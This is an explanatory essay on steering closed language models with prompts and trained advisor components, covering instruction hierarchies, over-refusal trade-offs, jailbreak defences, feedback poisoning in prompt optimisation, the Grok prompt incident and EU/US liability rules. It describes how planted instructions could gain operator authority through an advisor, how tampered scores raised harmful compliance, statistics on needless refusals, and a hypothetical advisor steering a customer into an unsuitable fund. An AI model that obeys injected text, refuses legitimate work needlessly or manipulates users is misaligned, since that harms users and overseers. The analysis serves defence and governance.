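A service with an advisor has no single prompt to verify, but an auditor can ask it the same questions every month and compare the answers. If the answers shift, the advisor, the closed model or the fixed part of the prompt has probably changed, and the auditor would need the operator's records to find out which. An operator might disguise the change with a simple instruction, such as the request for a formal tone that misled the software tested by Chen and colleagues.

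## Can a trained component make a closed model safer, or less safe?

The tax firm could train its advisor to make the closed model more cautious, such as with clients who want to hide income. An advisor trained only to please clients might instead weaken refusals that the provider built into the model. Safeguards that the firm does not control partly determine how much the advisor can change the model's behavior in either direction.

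### What holds a component back

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a trained component cannot change the weights that hold this training. Providers and operators may also run filters, separate programs that read the request or the answer and can block it. If an instruction gets past the closed model's training, a filter can still block it.

Closed models also learn an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the texts in the prompt that determines which to follow when they conflict. OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command and places it at the core of the document. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the 2025 order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Platform rules come from OpenAI and override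 everything below them. The developer is the operator, such as the tax firm. Guidelines are defaults that operators and users may change. Untrusted text includes quotations, retrieved documents and tool results, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information.

This leaves operators a lot of room. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version of the Model Spec let developers and users decide everything its rules did not settle. An advisor that has learned that a reader wants ten-word reviews stays well within those rules, but one that told the model to help a client hide income would probably conflict with a higher-priority rule.

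OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise its models' objectivity. The promise covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, but not services that other firms build on the same model.

### Where the advice goes

The same sentence carries more or less authority depending on where the operator's software inserts it. Suppose the advisor writes that the model should not claim a home-office deduction without a record, and the client insists on claiming it anyway. Under OpenAI's ranking, the outcome should depend on the position of the advice:

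| Position of the advice | Authority | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| System or developer message | The operator's | Follow the advice |
| Added to the client's message | The client's | Resolve what looks like a contradiction in the client's own request |
| Tool result | None of its own | Consider the advice, but follow the client |

The prompt rewriter by Cheng and colleagues replaces the user's wording, so the rewritten prompt has only the user's authority. An operator can use the system prompt to tell the model to give a tool's output more weight, as Anthropic suggests for its advisor tool.

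Giving advice a high position in the ranking also creates a risk. The advisor reads the client's documents, which might contain a planted instruction. If the closed model read that instruction directly, it should treat it as untrusted text. But if the advisor repeats the instruction in a note and the firm's software puts the note in the developer message, the instruction gains the firm's authority. A small advisor, probably with less safety training than the closed model, would then have let the instruction bypass the ranking. The firm could reduce this risk by placing the advice lower or limiting what the advisor reads.

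Models don't follow the ranking of instructions perfectly, and reminding them of it has a limited effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested eight kinds of hand-written system prompt on 13 models. Prompts that told models to put higher-ranking instructions first raised the share of responses that visibly did so from 1.32% to 9.12%. Prompts that told them to treat quoted text as data raised the share that visibly did so from 0.23% to 0.96%. The true rates may be much higher, because a language model sorted the responses without seeing the requests and could have missed cases where a model followed the right instruction without saying so.

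### More refusals or better judgement?

A system prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests simply by making it refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated this effect from better judgement using signal detection theory, a method common in psychology. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

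*c* = −½ [ *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*) ]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means the refusals distinguish better between safe and unsafe requests. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Prompts that emphasised refusing harmful requests produced an average *c* of 0.302, compared with 0.553 for prompts that emphasised direct answers. All 13 models moved in this direction. The kind of prompt had a smaller effect on *d*′, and it varied from model to model. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, the two values of *c* would mean the following:

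| Emphasis of the prompt | *c* | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.553 | 74% | 4.0% |
| Refusing harm | 0.302 | 82% | 6.7% |

The cautious prompt makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones. The safe requests in the test touch on sensitive subjects, so a tax firm's ordinary clients would probably get fewer needless refusals than the test shows.

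More precise wording did not solve the problem. When the prompts replaced a vague priority with explicit conditions and a default for uncertain cases, *c* fell from 0.506 to 0.363, but the change in *d*′, from 2.36 to 2.41, could be due to chance. The evidence on current closed models is limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests. A person who checked 105 of these three models' responses agreed with the automatic label on only 68.6% of them.

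*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) similarly found that system prompts that put safety above helpfulness made needless refusals more common on three sets of harmless requests. The paper's remedy adjusts the probability of each next token, which a customer with text-only access cannot do.

### Prompts optimised to resist misuse

An automated search might find protective wording that people would not think of. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), which Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) introduced in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searches for a short text that makes a model keep refusing harmful requests under attack. The attacks are *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The search aims for

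min over *s* of E[ −log *M*( refusal | *A*\*(*x*) ⊕ *s* ) ]

where *s* is the protective text, *x* is a harmful request and *A*\* is the jailbreak that works best against the current *s*. RPO alternates between two steps. It picks the most effective jailbreak for each of 25 harmful requests, then swaps single tokens in *s* to make a refusal more likely. Every 50 rounds, it chooses the jailbreaks again so that *s* does not adapt to just one of them. The token swaps require gradients, so the researchers ran the search on the open model Llama 2 7B and moved the finished text, 20 tokens long, to closed models.

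In the main result, an attack called PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 50% of the time without the text and 6% of the time with it. But PAIR was one of three attacks used in the search. On HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests, the average success rate of six attacks on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%, and most of that drop came from another attack used in the search. For the four attacks not used in the search, the average fell from 14.8% to 13.5%. Even PAIR's success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, perhaps because HarmBench includes kinds of harm, such as copyright infringement, that were missing from the 25 training requests.

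The protective text lowered GPT-4's score from 9.32 to 9.20 and GPT-3.5's from 8.32 to 7.81 on a benchmark that rates conversations out of ten. Zhou and colleagues report that it caused no needless refusals. However, the two benchmarks they used to measure side effects cover only conversation and general knowledge. Neither tests harmless requests that look dangerous, which models are most likely to refuse needlessly. The models also sometimes mentioned the protective text in their answers, mainly when the user's request was short.

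Providers have since replaced the closed models in this study, and there is little evidence on how well optimised protective prompts work with the closed models of late 2026. These prompts may not transfer well between models. In newer work, the AEGIS prompt described earlier lost most of its protective effect on a smaller model from the same family.

Gupta and Tanwisuth propose a better target for future searches, which could score each candidate on *d*′ and *c*, and on whether the model asks for clarification or offers safe help when it doesn't need to refuse outright. They leave open whether one prompt can improve all of these together.

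### When the reward covers only the task

A search can also make a model less safe when nobody intends it. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, used an optimiser called TextGrad, in which a language model reads scored responses and revises the system prompt. GPT-4.1 was both the steered model and the model that wrote the revisions. For 50 rounds, the search used harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers then measured how many of 300 other harmful requests GPT-4.1 answered:

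| What the search rewarded | Harmful requests answered before | Highest share during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Helpfulness, separated more strictly from harmlessness | 8% | 24% |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% |

Nobody tampered with the scores in these runs. The helpfulness score apparently also reflected whether an answer was harmless, and the optimiser responded to its first batch of harmful requests by adding a rule against fulfilling them. The correctness score reflected harmlessness less, so it rewarded the search less for preserving refusals.

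These figures probably overstate the danger for a tax firm, because every training request was harmful. They also come from the worst of 50 rounds, so a firm that stopped at a different round might get a safer prompt. Still, a firm that rewards only correct tax figures should check refusals separately, since its reward does not measure them.

Researchers seem to have published few measurements of this kind. Zhao and colleagues measured only compliance with harmful requests, not honesty or bias. The sycophancy experiment described earlier used a deliberately flawed reward, so it does not show how often an ordinary task reward makes a model less honest. Evidence on advisors is weaker, since Asawa and colleagues did not include refusals when they looked for side effects.

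### Tampering with the feedback

An attacker who can alter the feedback that guides the search can influence the prompt without touching the closed model. This could happen if, for example, the operator buys scores from an outside service or learns from requests that anyone can submit. Zhao and colleagues tested both weaknesses on GPT-4.1.

In one test, researchers secretly replaced the score with one that rewarded harmful answers, but still told the optimiser to improve helpfulness. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 7% to as much as 54%. A quite different optimiser, Trace, gave almost the same result. Adding harmful requests while keeping the ordinary helpfulness score had no such effect, so in these tests the feedback was a more serious weakness than the requests.

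In another test, the attacker could plant false feedback inside the requests but could not change the score. Compliance rose from 7% to as much as 30%, and still reached 18% when only a tenth of the training requests came from the harmful set.

The proposed defence marks where each request begins and ends, so that the optimiser can identify feedback inside a request as false. This cut the increase caused by false feedback from 23 percentage points to 7, without lowering the helpfulness score. It would not help against a tampered score, which arrives through the genuine channel. Zhao and colleagues suggest guarding against tampered scores by collecting several independent scores and investigating when they disagree, but they did not test this.

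In these experiments, a person who read the final prompt would also have a good chance of noticing the damage, since one of the worst prompts contained an explicit instruction to minimise refusals. An advisor has no such prompt to read, because whatever it learned from false feedback is in its weights. Someone who can edit the live prompt or replace the advisor does not need to tamper with feedback, as the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt showed.

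The same training loop can also serve a harmful reward that its owner has chosen on purpose.

### How far can a prompt move a fixed model?

A few tokens can change a model's next word dramatically. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the idea of a *reachable set* from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. For a text *x* and prompts of at most *k* tokens, it is

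*R*_k(*x*) = { *y* : some prompt *a* of at most *k* tokens makes *M* output *y* after *a* ⊕ *x* }

The experiments assumed that the model always picks its most likely next token, and *y* was a single token. The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen next token. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was any of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. When they drew targets from the whole vocabulary, including very unlikely tokens, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon 7B. A suitable prompt may exist even when the search fails to find one, so the true figures could be higher.

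They also proved a limit for a single *attention* layer, the part of a model where tokens exchange information. A desired output is out of reach if, at any position *i* in the text,

‖ *Y*_⊥,i ‖ > *k* · *γ*_i

Here *Y*_⊥,i is the part of the layer's unprompted output that does not point towards the desired output, and *γ*_i is a limit on how much one prompt token can contribute. *γ*_i depends on the layer's weights, the text and the size of the token vectors. Doubling the prompt's length therefore at most doubles the size of the error it can correct.

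These results do not show how controllable a current closed model is. The theorem covers one layer, while real models have many. The experiments used models from 2023 that lacked the safety training of current chatbots, and the search for longer prompts needed the models' gradients. Controlling one token is also much easier than controlling a whole tax return.

### Selecting what the model has already learned

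Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved a different kind of limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Attention assigns each token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose three words in a client's profile have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prompt takes half of the attention, they become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The ratio among the three words is still 6 to 3 to 1. In symbols, the layer's output changes from *o* to

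(1 − *α*) *o* + *α* *p*

where *α* is the share of attention that the prompt takes and *p* is what the prompt contributes. The prompt can dilute the original output and pull it in a new direction, but it cannot make the layer compare the client's words differently. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot teach a model a task that requires new attention patterns.

This argument is exact only when the layer's other inputs stay the same. In a deep model, the prompt changes what the early layers pass on, which can change how later layers distribute their attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that trained prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in real models but still performed badly, so the fixed ratio cannot fully explain why such methods fail.

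*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example of what prompts cannot do. Suppose a model has learned to predict coin flips from coins whose chance of heads could be anything, with every value equally likely. After a prompt showing *h* heads and *t* tails, the ideal predictor gives each possible chance of heads *q* a weight proportional to

*q*^h (1 − *q*)^t

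This curve never has more than one peak. A sequence of flips can therefore make the model predict as if the coin were fair or favoured heads, but not as if it were one of two particular coins, say with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, because that would require two peaks. In the experiments, soft prompts could not make the model predict optimally in the two-coin case either. Changing the weights is less limited because it can alter how the model responds to the flips.

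*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a soft prompt can make even an untrained attention layer approximate a wide range of functions, but its proof assumes that the prompt's vectors can be chosen freely, which a text interface doesn't allow. For text prompts, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no model with fixed weights can solve every task with a prompt of reasonable length. It also shows that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Attackers and defenders both face this difficulty, although a prompt far from the best may be enough for either of them.

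### What kind of control this is

A protective prompt makes some answers less likely, but other text in the same request can make them likely again. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. The theorem does not show how hard such a prompt is to find or whether a filter would stop it. But a protective instruction does not change the weights, so it gives the firm no stronger guarantee than the training does.

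Suppose a good instruction cuts the rate of unsupported deductions from one return in 1,000 to one in 10,000. About 100 in every million returns would still contain one. If the firm must never file such a deduction, it should have an ordinary program check every claim against the client's records and stop the return when a record is missing. The program would enforce the rule regardless of what the advisor wrote or which closed model read it.

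## Who is responsible when a steered model causes harm?

The tax firm trained its own advisor and chose the reward, so it can't blame a supplier if the advice leads to an incorrect return. Responsibility is harder to divide when several companies contribute to an answer. Suppose a bank builds a savings assistant on a closed model and buys an advisor from a supplier. The supplier trained the advisor with a reward based on how often customers accepted a recommendation.

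A customer named Marta has €40,000 that she needs in six months for a deposit on a house. The advisor sends the closed model a note that she is unhappy with her interest rate and an instruction to explain how the bank's share fund has outperformed savings accounts over ten years. Both claims are true. The closed model recommends the fund without mentioning her deadline. Marta invests the money, the fund falls by 30%, and she loses €12,000.

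### What each party could have done

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the closed model | The model's weights and filters | The text of each request, but not how the supplier trained the advisor | Whether the model warns customers when advice in its prompt conflicts with their needs |
| Advisor's supplier | The advisor's weights and the reward | That the reward ignored whether a recommendation suited the customer | How the advisor treats people who need their money soon |
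| Bank | The choice of advisor, the rest of the prompt and the decision to launch | Marta's deadline and the fund's risk | The assistant's answers with and without the advisor |
| Marta | Her question and her decision to invest | Her deadline | Very little, since she never saw the note |

The bank had the best chance of preventing the loss. It could have tested the assistant on customers with short deadlines, or added an ordinary program to block share funds for money needed within a year. The supplier also deserves much of the blame, because it chose a reward that favored persuasion. If the supplier had hidden the notes from the bank, as some commercial services do, the bank couldn't have checked as much, but it would still have chosen to launch a service it couldn't inspect.

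The provider's share of responsibility depends on what its model would have done alone. The bank could run Marta's profile 100 times with the note and 100 times without. If the model recommended the fund 80 times with the note and 5 times without it, the note caused most of the risk. If the counts were 80 and 75, the supplier could fairly argue that its advisor made little difference. In either case, the closed model had Marta's deadline in its prompt and failed to warn her.

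Whether Marta gets her money back depends mainly on contract law, liability law and the rules for selling investments. AI laws mostly impose duties that regulators enforce.

### How xAI traced Grok's replies to a prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone altered the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal policies and core values.

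xAI already had a review process for changes to prompts, but whoever made the change got around it. As Neowin reported, the company did not disclose who that was. It was also not the first such incident. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February as well, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

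The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

A readable prompt probably made the investigation much easier. xAI could compare the altered prompt with the previous version, see that the new instruction concerned the same topic as the strange replies, and restore the old text without retraining anything. The fault was also easy to notice because the instruction accompanied every request and the same subject kept appearing in unrelated conversations.

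Reading the prompt did not explain all of Grok's behavior, however. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. The prompt that xAI published afterwards told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, so the ordinary instructions might have contributed too. xAI could have tested this by asking the same questions with each version of the prompt, but outsiders could not because the company's statement described the altered text without quoting it.

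An advisor would make such an investigation harder. If an employee of the supplier secretly retrained the bank's advisor to favour the share fund, there would be no added sentence to find, and each note could look reasonable on its own. Customers' losses would look like ordinary investment losses. To find the cause, the bank would have to compare the notes written for many customers and run the old and new advisors on the same profiles. It could run the old advisor only if the supplier had kept the old weights.

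It was also clear that xAI had to answer for Grok, because it both made the model and ran the service. In Marta's case, three companies each hold a different part of the evidence, and each has a reason to blame the other two.

### Who counts as a provider under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for two roles. A model provider supplies a general-purpose model, such as the closed model in the bank's assistant. A system provider develops a complete AI system, or has one developed for it, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses such a system in its work. A bank that builds its own assistant and uses it to serve customers is both a system provider and a deployer. According to PPC Land, under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the upstream company is responsible for the model and the downstream company for the system.

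The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* names credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as the financial examples. Advice on where to put savings isn't among them, so Marta's case probably falls outside the high-risk rules despite her loss. The bank must still tell her that she is dealing with AI, though this duty doesn't require it to tell her about the advisor. Regulators have been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026.

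If the bank used the same closed model and advisor to decide whether Marta should get a loan, the high-risk rules would apply once they take effect. The Commission published draft guidelines on which uses count as high-risk on May 19, 2026. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes exceptions for uses such as a narrow procedural task or improving work a person has already finished. An assistant that tidied the wording of a loan officer's report might qualify, but one that scored applicants would not. The scope of the separate exception for fraud detection is less clear (DLA Piper, 2026).

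Article 25 of the Act sets out when another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives three routes:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

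A company can change an AI system's purpose without changing its technology. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose system. The tool sends job descriptions, CVs and a carefully written prompt template through an interface, and gets back a ranked list of candidates. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general assistant a high-risk purpose. The paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, though Schnurr is solely responsible for its conclusions.

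By the same reasoning, a bank that used a general assistant to score loan applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, with or without an advisor. The advisor's supplier would be in a different position if it sold a general tool and the bank chose to use it for loans. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component for it, covering the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An advisor built on an open model such as Qwen might count as one, although its training has narrowed what it does.

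The law is less settled on ordinary office use. Schnurr asks whether a company becomes a provider if its personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates but rank them by hand. A low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. He also argues that the rule on changed purposes fits poorly when an autonomous system takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. An advisor could cause this if it learned to steer a savings assistant into judging customers' creditworthiness.

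### Does an advisor modify the closed model?

A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying someone else's. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle when this happens, so the Commission gave its own interpretation in its 2025 guidelines. A court could disagree with that interpretation.

The guidelines look for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They presume such a change when

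*C*_mod > ⅓ × *C*_orig

where *C*_mod is the computation used for the modification and *C*_orig is the computation used to train the original model. Freshfields explains what to do when the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it. It should then use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

An advisor leaves the closed model's weights alone, so on a natural reading *C*_mod is zero for that model. The supplier did modify the open model that became the advisor, but almost certainly not by enough. Suppose it trained seven billion weights on 32,000 notes, the number of calls in the earlier cost estimate, with about 1,000 tokens of text for each. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training would take

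6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 25,000 times less than even the lower fallback threshold. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning and adaptation will stay below the threshold. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that did exceed it would have to document only its own changes, such as new data sources and training methods.

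Training computation is a poor measure of what an advisor can do. In the tax experiment, an advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by more than 18 percentage points, on a small test set, without retraining GPT-5.2. This gain could support an argument that the combination has different capabilities from the original model, but it seems more natural to treat the combination as a new system than as a modified model. The Act's rules on systems depend on purpose and risk instead of training computation, so an advisor for a use outside the high-risk list can substantially change a service without triggering either set of provider duties.

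### When the supplier updates the advisor

A high-risk system must go through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Suppose the bank's loan system passes, and the supplier then sends a retrained advisor. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated. Schnurr discusses a similar case in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. He notes that a provider can strategically choose to write the initial assessment broadly, which allows more updates without a new assessment.

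Updating one part of a system can also cause trouble in parts that nobody changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk, and other systems use that estimate to guide anaesthesia and set alarm levels. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the others may receive scores outside the range on which the hospital's vendors tested them. Similarly, a retrained advisor might write notes that look better on their own but lead the closed model to reject applicants it would previously have accepted.

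The Commission's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until it publishes them, the bank would be wise to retest the whole system whenever the supplier changes the advisor, whatever the legal classification turns out to be.

### What the EU requires companies to record

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* places a similar duty on providers.

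Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If the supplier runs the advisor and returns only the finished answer, the bank may have no notes to keep. The bank could use the written agreement to require the supplier to save the notes and hand them over on request.

The Act also doesn't specifically require anyone to log the instructions that one model gives another. Article 12 is meant to ensure an appropriate level of traceability, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that a log without the advisor's notes doesn't provide it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor delegation. This is an academic argument about what Article 12 should mean, not an official interpretation.

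These duties do not apply yet because the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26 apply from December 2, 2027, to uses on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, which includes credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products such as medical devices. A bank that used an advisor to score loan applicants in October 2026 would have no duty under these articles to keep the advisor's notes, though financial or data protection law might require it to.

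Once the rules apply, deployers will also have to assign competent people to oversee the system. If deployers have reason to believe that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Loan applicants will have a right to know that the bank used such a system on their application, but Article 26 gives them no right to read the prompt.

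### What US agencies can ask vendors to disclose

The United States has rules on disclosing prompts in federal purchasing. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies what to request when they buy a language model. The memorandum carries out a July 2025 executive order that requires models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum does not regulate a private bank's dealings with its customers.

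Some reports of these rules could give the impression that vendors must disclose their system prompts, but the memorandum has two levels:

| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase | An acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; resources for users; a way for users to report bad outputs |
| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | Details such as system prompts, filters, results of bias tests, and changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model |

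An agency can therefore buy a model without asking for its system prompt. The memorandum also directs agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where feasible.

Suppose the bank sold its assistant to an agency that helps federal employees plan for retirement. At the enhanced level, the agency could ask the bank about anything it had added to change the closed model's output. The memorandum's examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and content filters. An advisor seems to fit this category, but the memorandum does not specify what a vendor should disclose when the instructions differ for each user. The agency would probably learn more from a description of the advisor and its reward than from a few sample notes. Agencies should also consider asking for updated documents when a vendor adds new components.

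Vendors have a reason to cooperate because the memorandum tells agencies to make compliance with these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and in May the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory procedures for its own contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

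Lawyers and policy experts disagree about how much this achieves. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the memorandum the federal government's most significant AI regulation so far, because the government is such a large customer, but also describes it as relatively limited. The memorandum requires vendors to provide information and does not ban any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that reads only the vendor's own test results would learn little about what the vendor chose not to test.

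### What a provider's terms can and cannot do

The bank has to accept the provider's terms before it can use a closed model. These usually include an acceptable use policy, which Vought describes as the developer's account of appropriate and inappropriate uses. The bank's whole service has to comply with that policy, including whatever the advisor adds. If the advisor writes an instruction that breaks the policy, the provider is unlikely to excuse the bank, since the bank chose to send it.

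Under Article 25, when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give targeted access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore put this restriction in its terms to avoid helping the bank with a loan service. The bank would then have the duties of a system provider but less information to help it meet them.

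A sentence in the terms may not be enough to keep the provider's own product out of the high-risk category, though. In its draft guidelines, according to DLA Piper, the Commission expects a provider to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently across all its documents. Many providers advertise general-purpose products for areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, and may not be able to disclaim the classification in small print. The final guidelines could be more lenient.

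Contracts divide responsibility among the companies that sign them, and Marta isn't a party to them. A supplier's promise to cover the bank's losses might decide which company eventually pays, but it wouldn't normally stop her from bringing a claim against the bank. The bank also can't always get the promises it needs. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, warns that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify every company further up the supply chain, let alone make a contract with each one. It suggests passing information from company to company through existing contracts. The AI Office may publish template terms for this purpose, but companies wouldn't have to use them.

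### Should the law require disclosure?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure want companies to publish their prompts or list their steering components in a public register. The Grok incident supports part of their case, because a standing instruction can affect millions of users who have no other reliable way to learn about it. Voluntary publication has also been uneven. According to techyes, only a few of the major AI companies it checked, including xAI and Anthropic, had published their system prompts by May 2025.

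A register could be useful even without the text of every prompt. If it had listed the advisor's supplier, version and training reward, a consumer group could have noticed that the bank's assistant was built to get recommendations accepted. Other banks using the same advisor could have learned of Marta's case and checked for similar cases among their own customers.

The opposing view is that the law should regulate what a service does and let companies decide how to build it. Google made a similar argument to the EU in 2021, saying it preferred testing inputs and outputs to inspecting source code. The argument is somewhat persuasive for advisors. Marta's note contained two true statements and no objectionable instruction, so publishing it would have revealed little. Publishing every note would also expose customers' finances and help competitors copy the advisor. If the bank had to pay for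 unsuitable recommendations, it would have a reason to test the whole assistant, however it worked. Such a rule also would not need rewriting when companies replaced advisors with something else.

But such a rule works only if somebody can detect the harm and find its cause. Suppose adding the advisor makes the assistant recommend the share fund to 4% of customers with short deadlines instead of 1%. No single customer could see this difference, and in a year when shares rise, nobody would complain. The bank could measure the difference, but has little reason to look while the fund is selling well. A regulator that did find the pattern would need the notes and the old versions of the advisor to decide whether the bank, the supplier or the provider was responsible.

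Regulating outcomes therefore requires some disclosure, though not necessarily to the public. CERRE distinguishes public disclosure, confidential exchange between companies, and disclosure to regulators for the most sensitive material. The public could learn that the bank's assistant uses an advisor and what the advisor's reward measures. The bank could receive the advisor's notes about its own customers and a list of known failures, and a regulator could inspect the advisor's weights and training records after a serious complaint. A fixed system prompt for a public chatbot is easier to publish in full, because it contains no customer data and one reader can check it for everyone. Marta would also need a right to see the note the advisor wrote about her, because neither a published system prompt nor a register entry would contain it.
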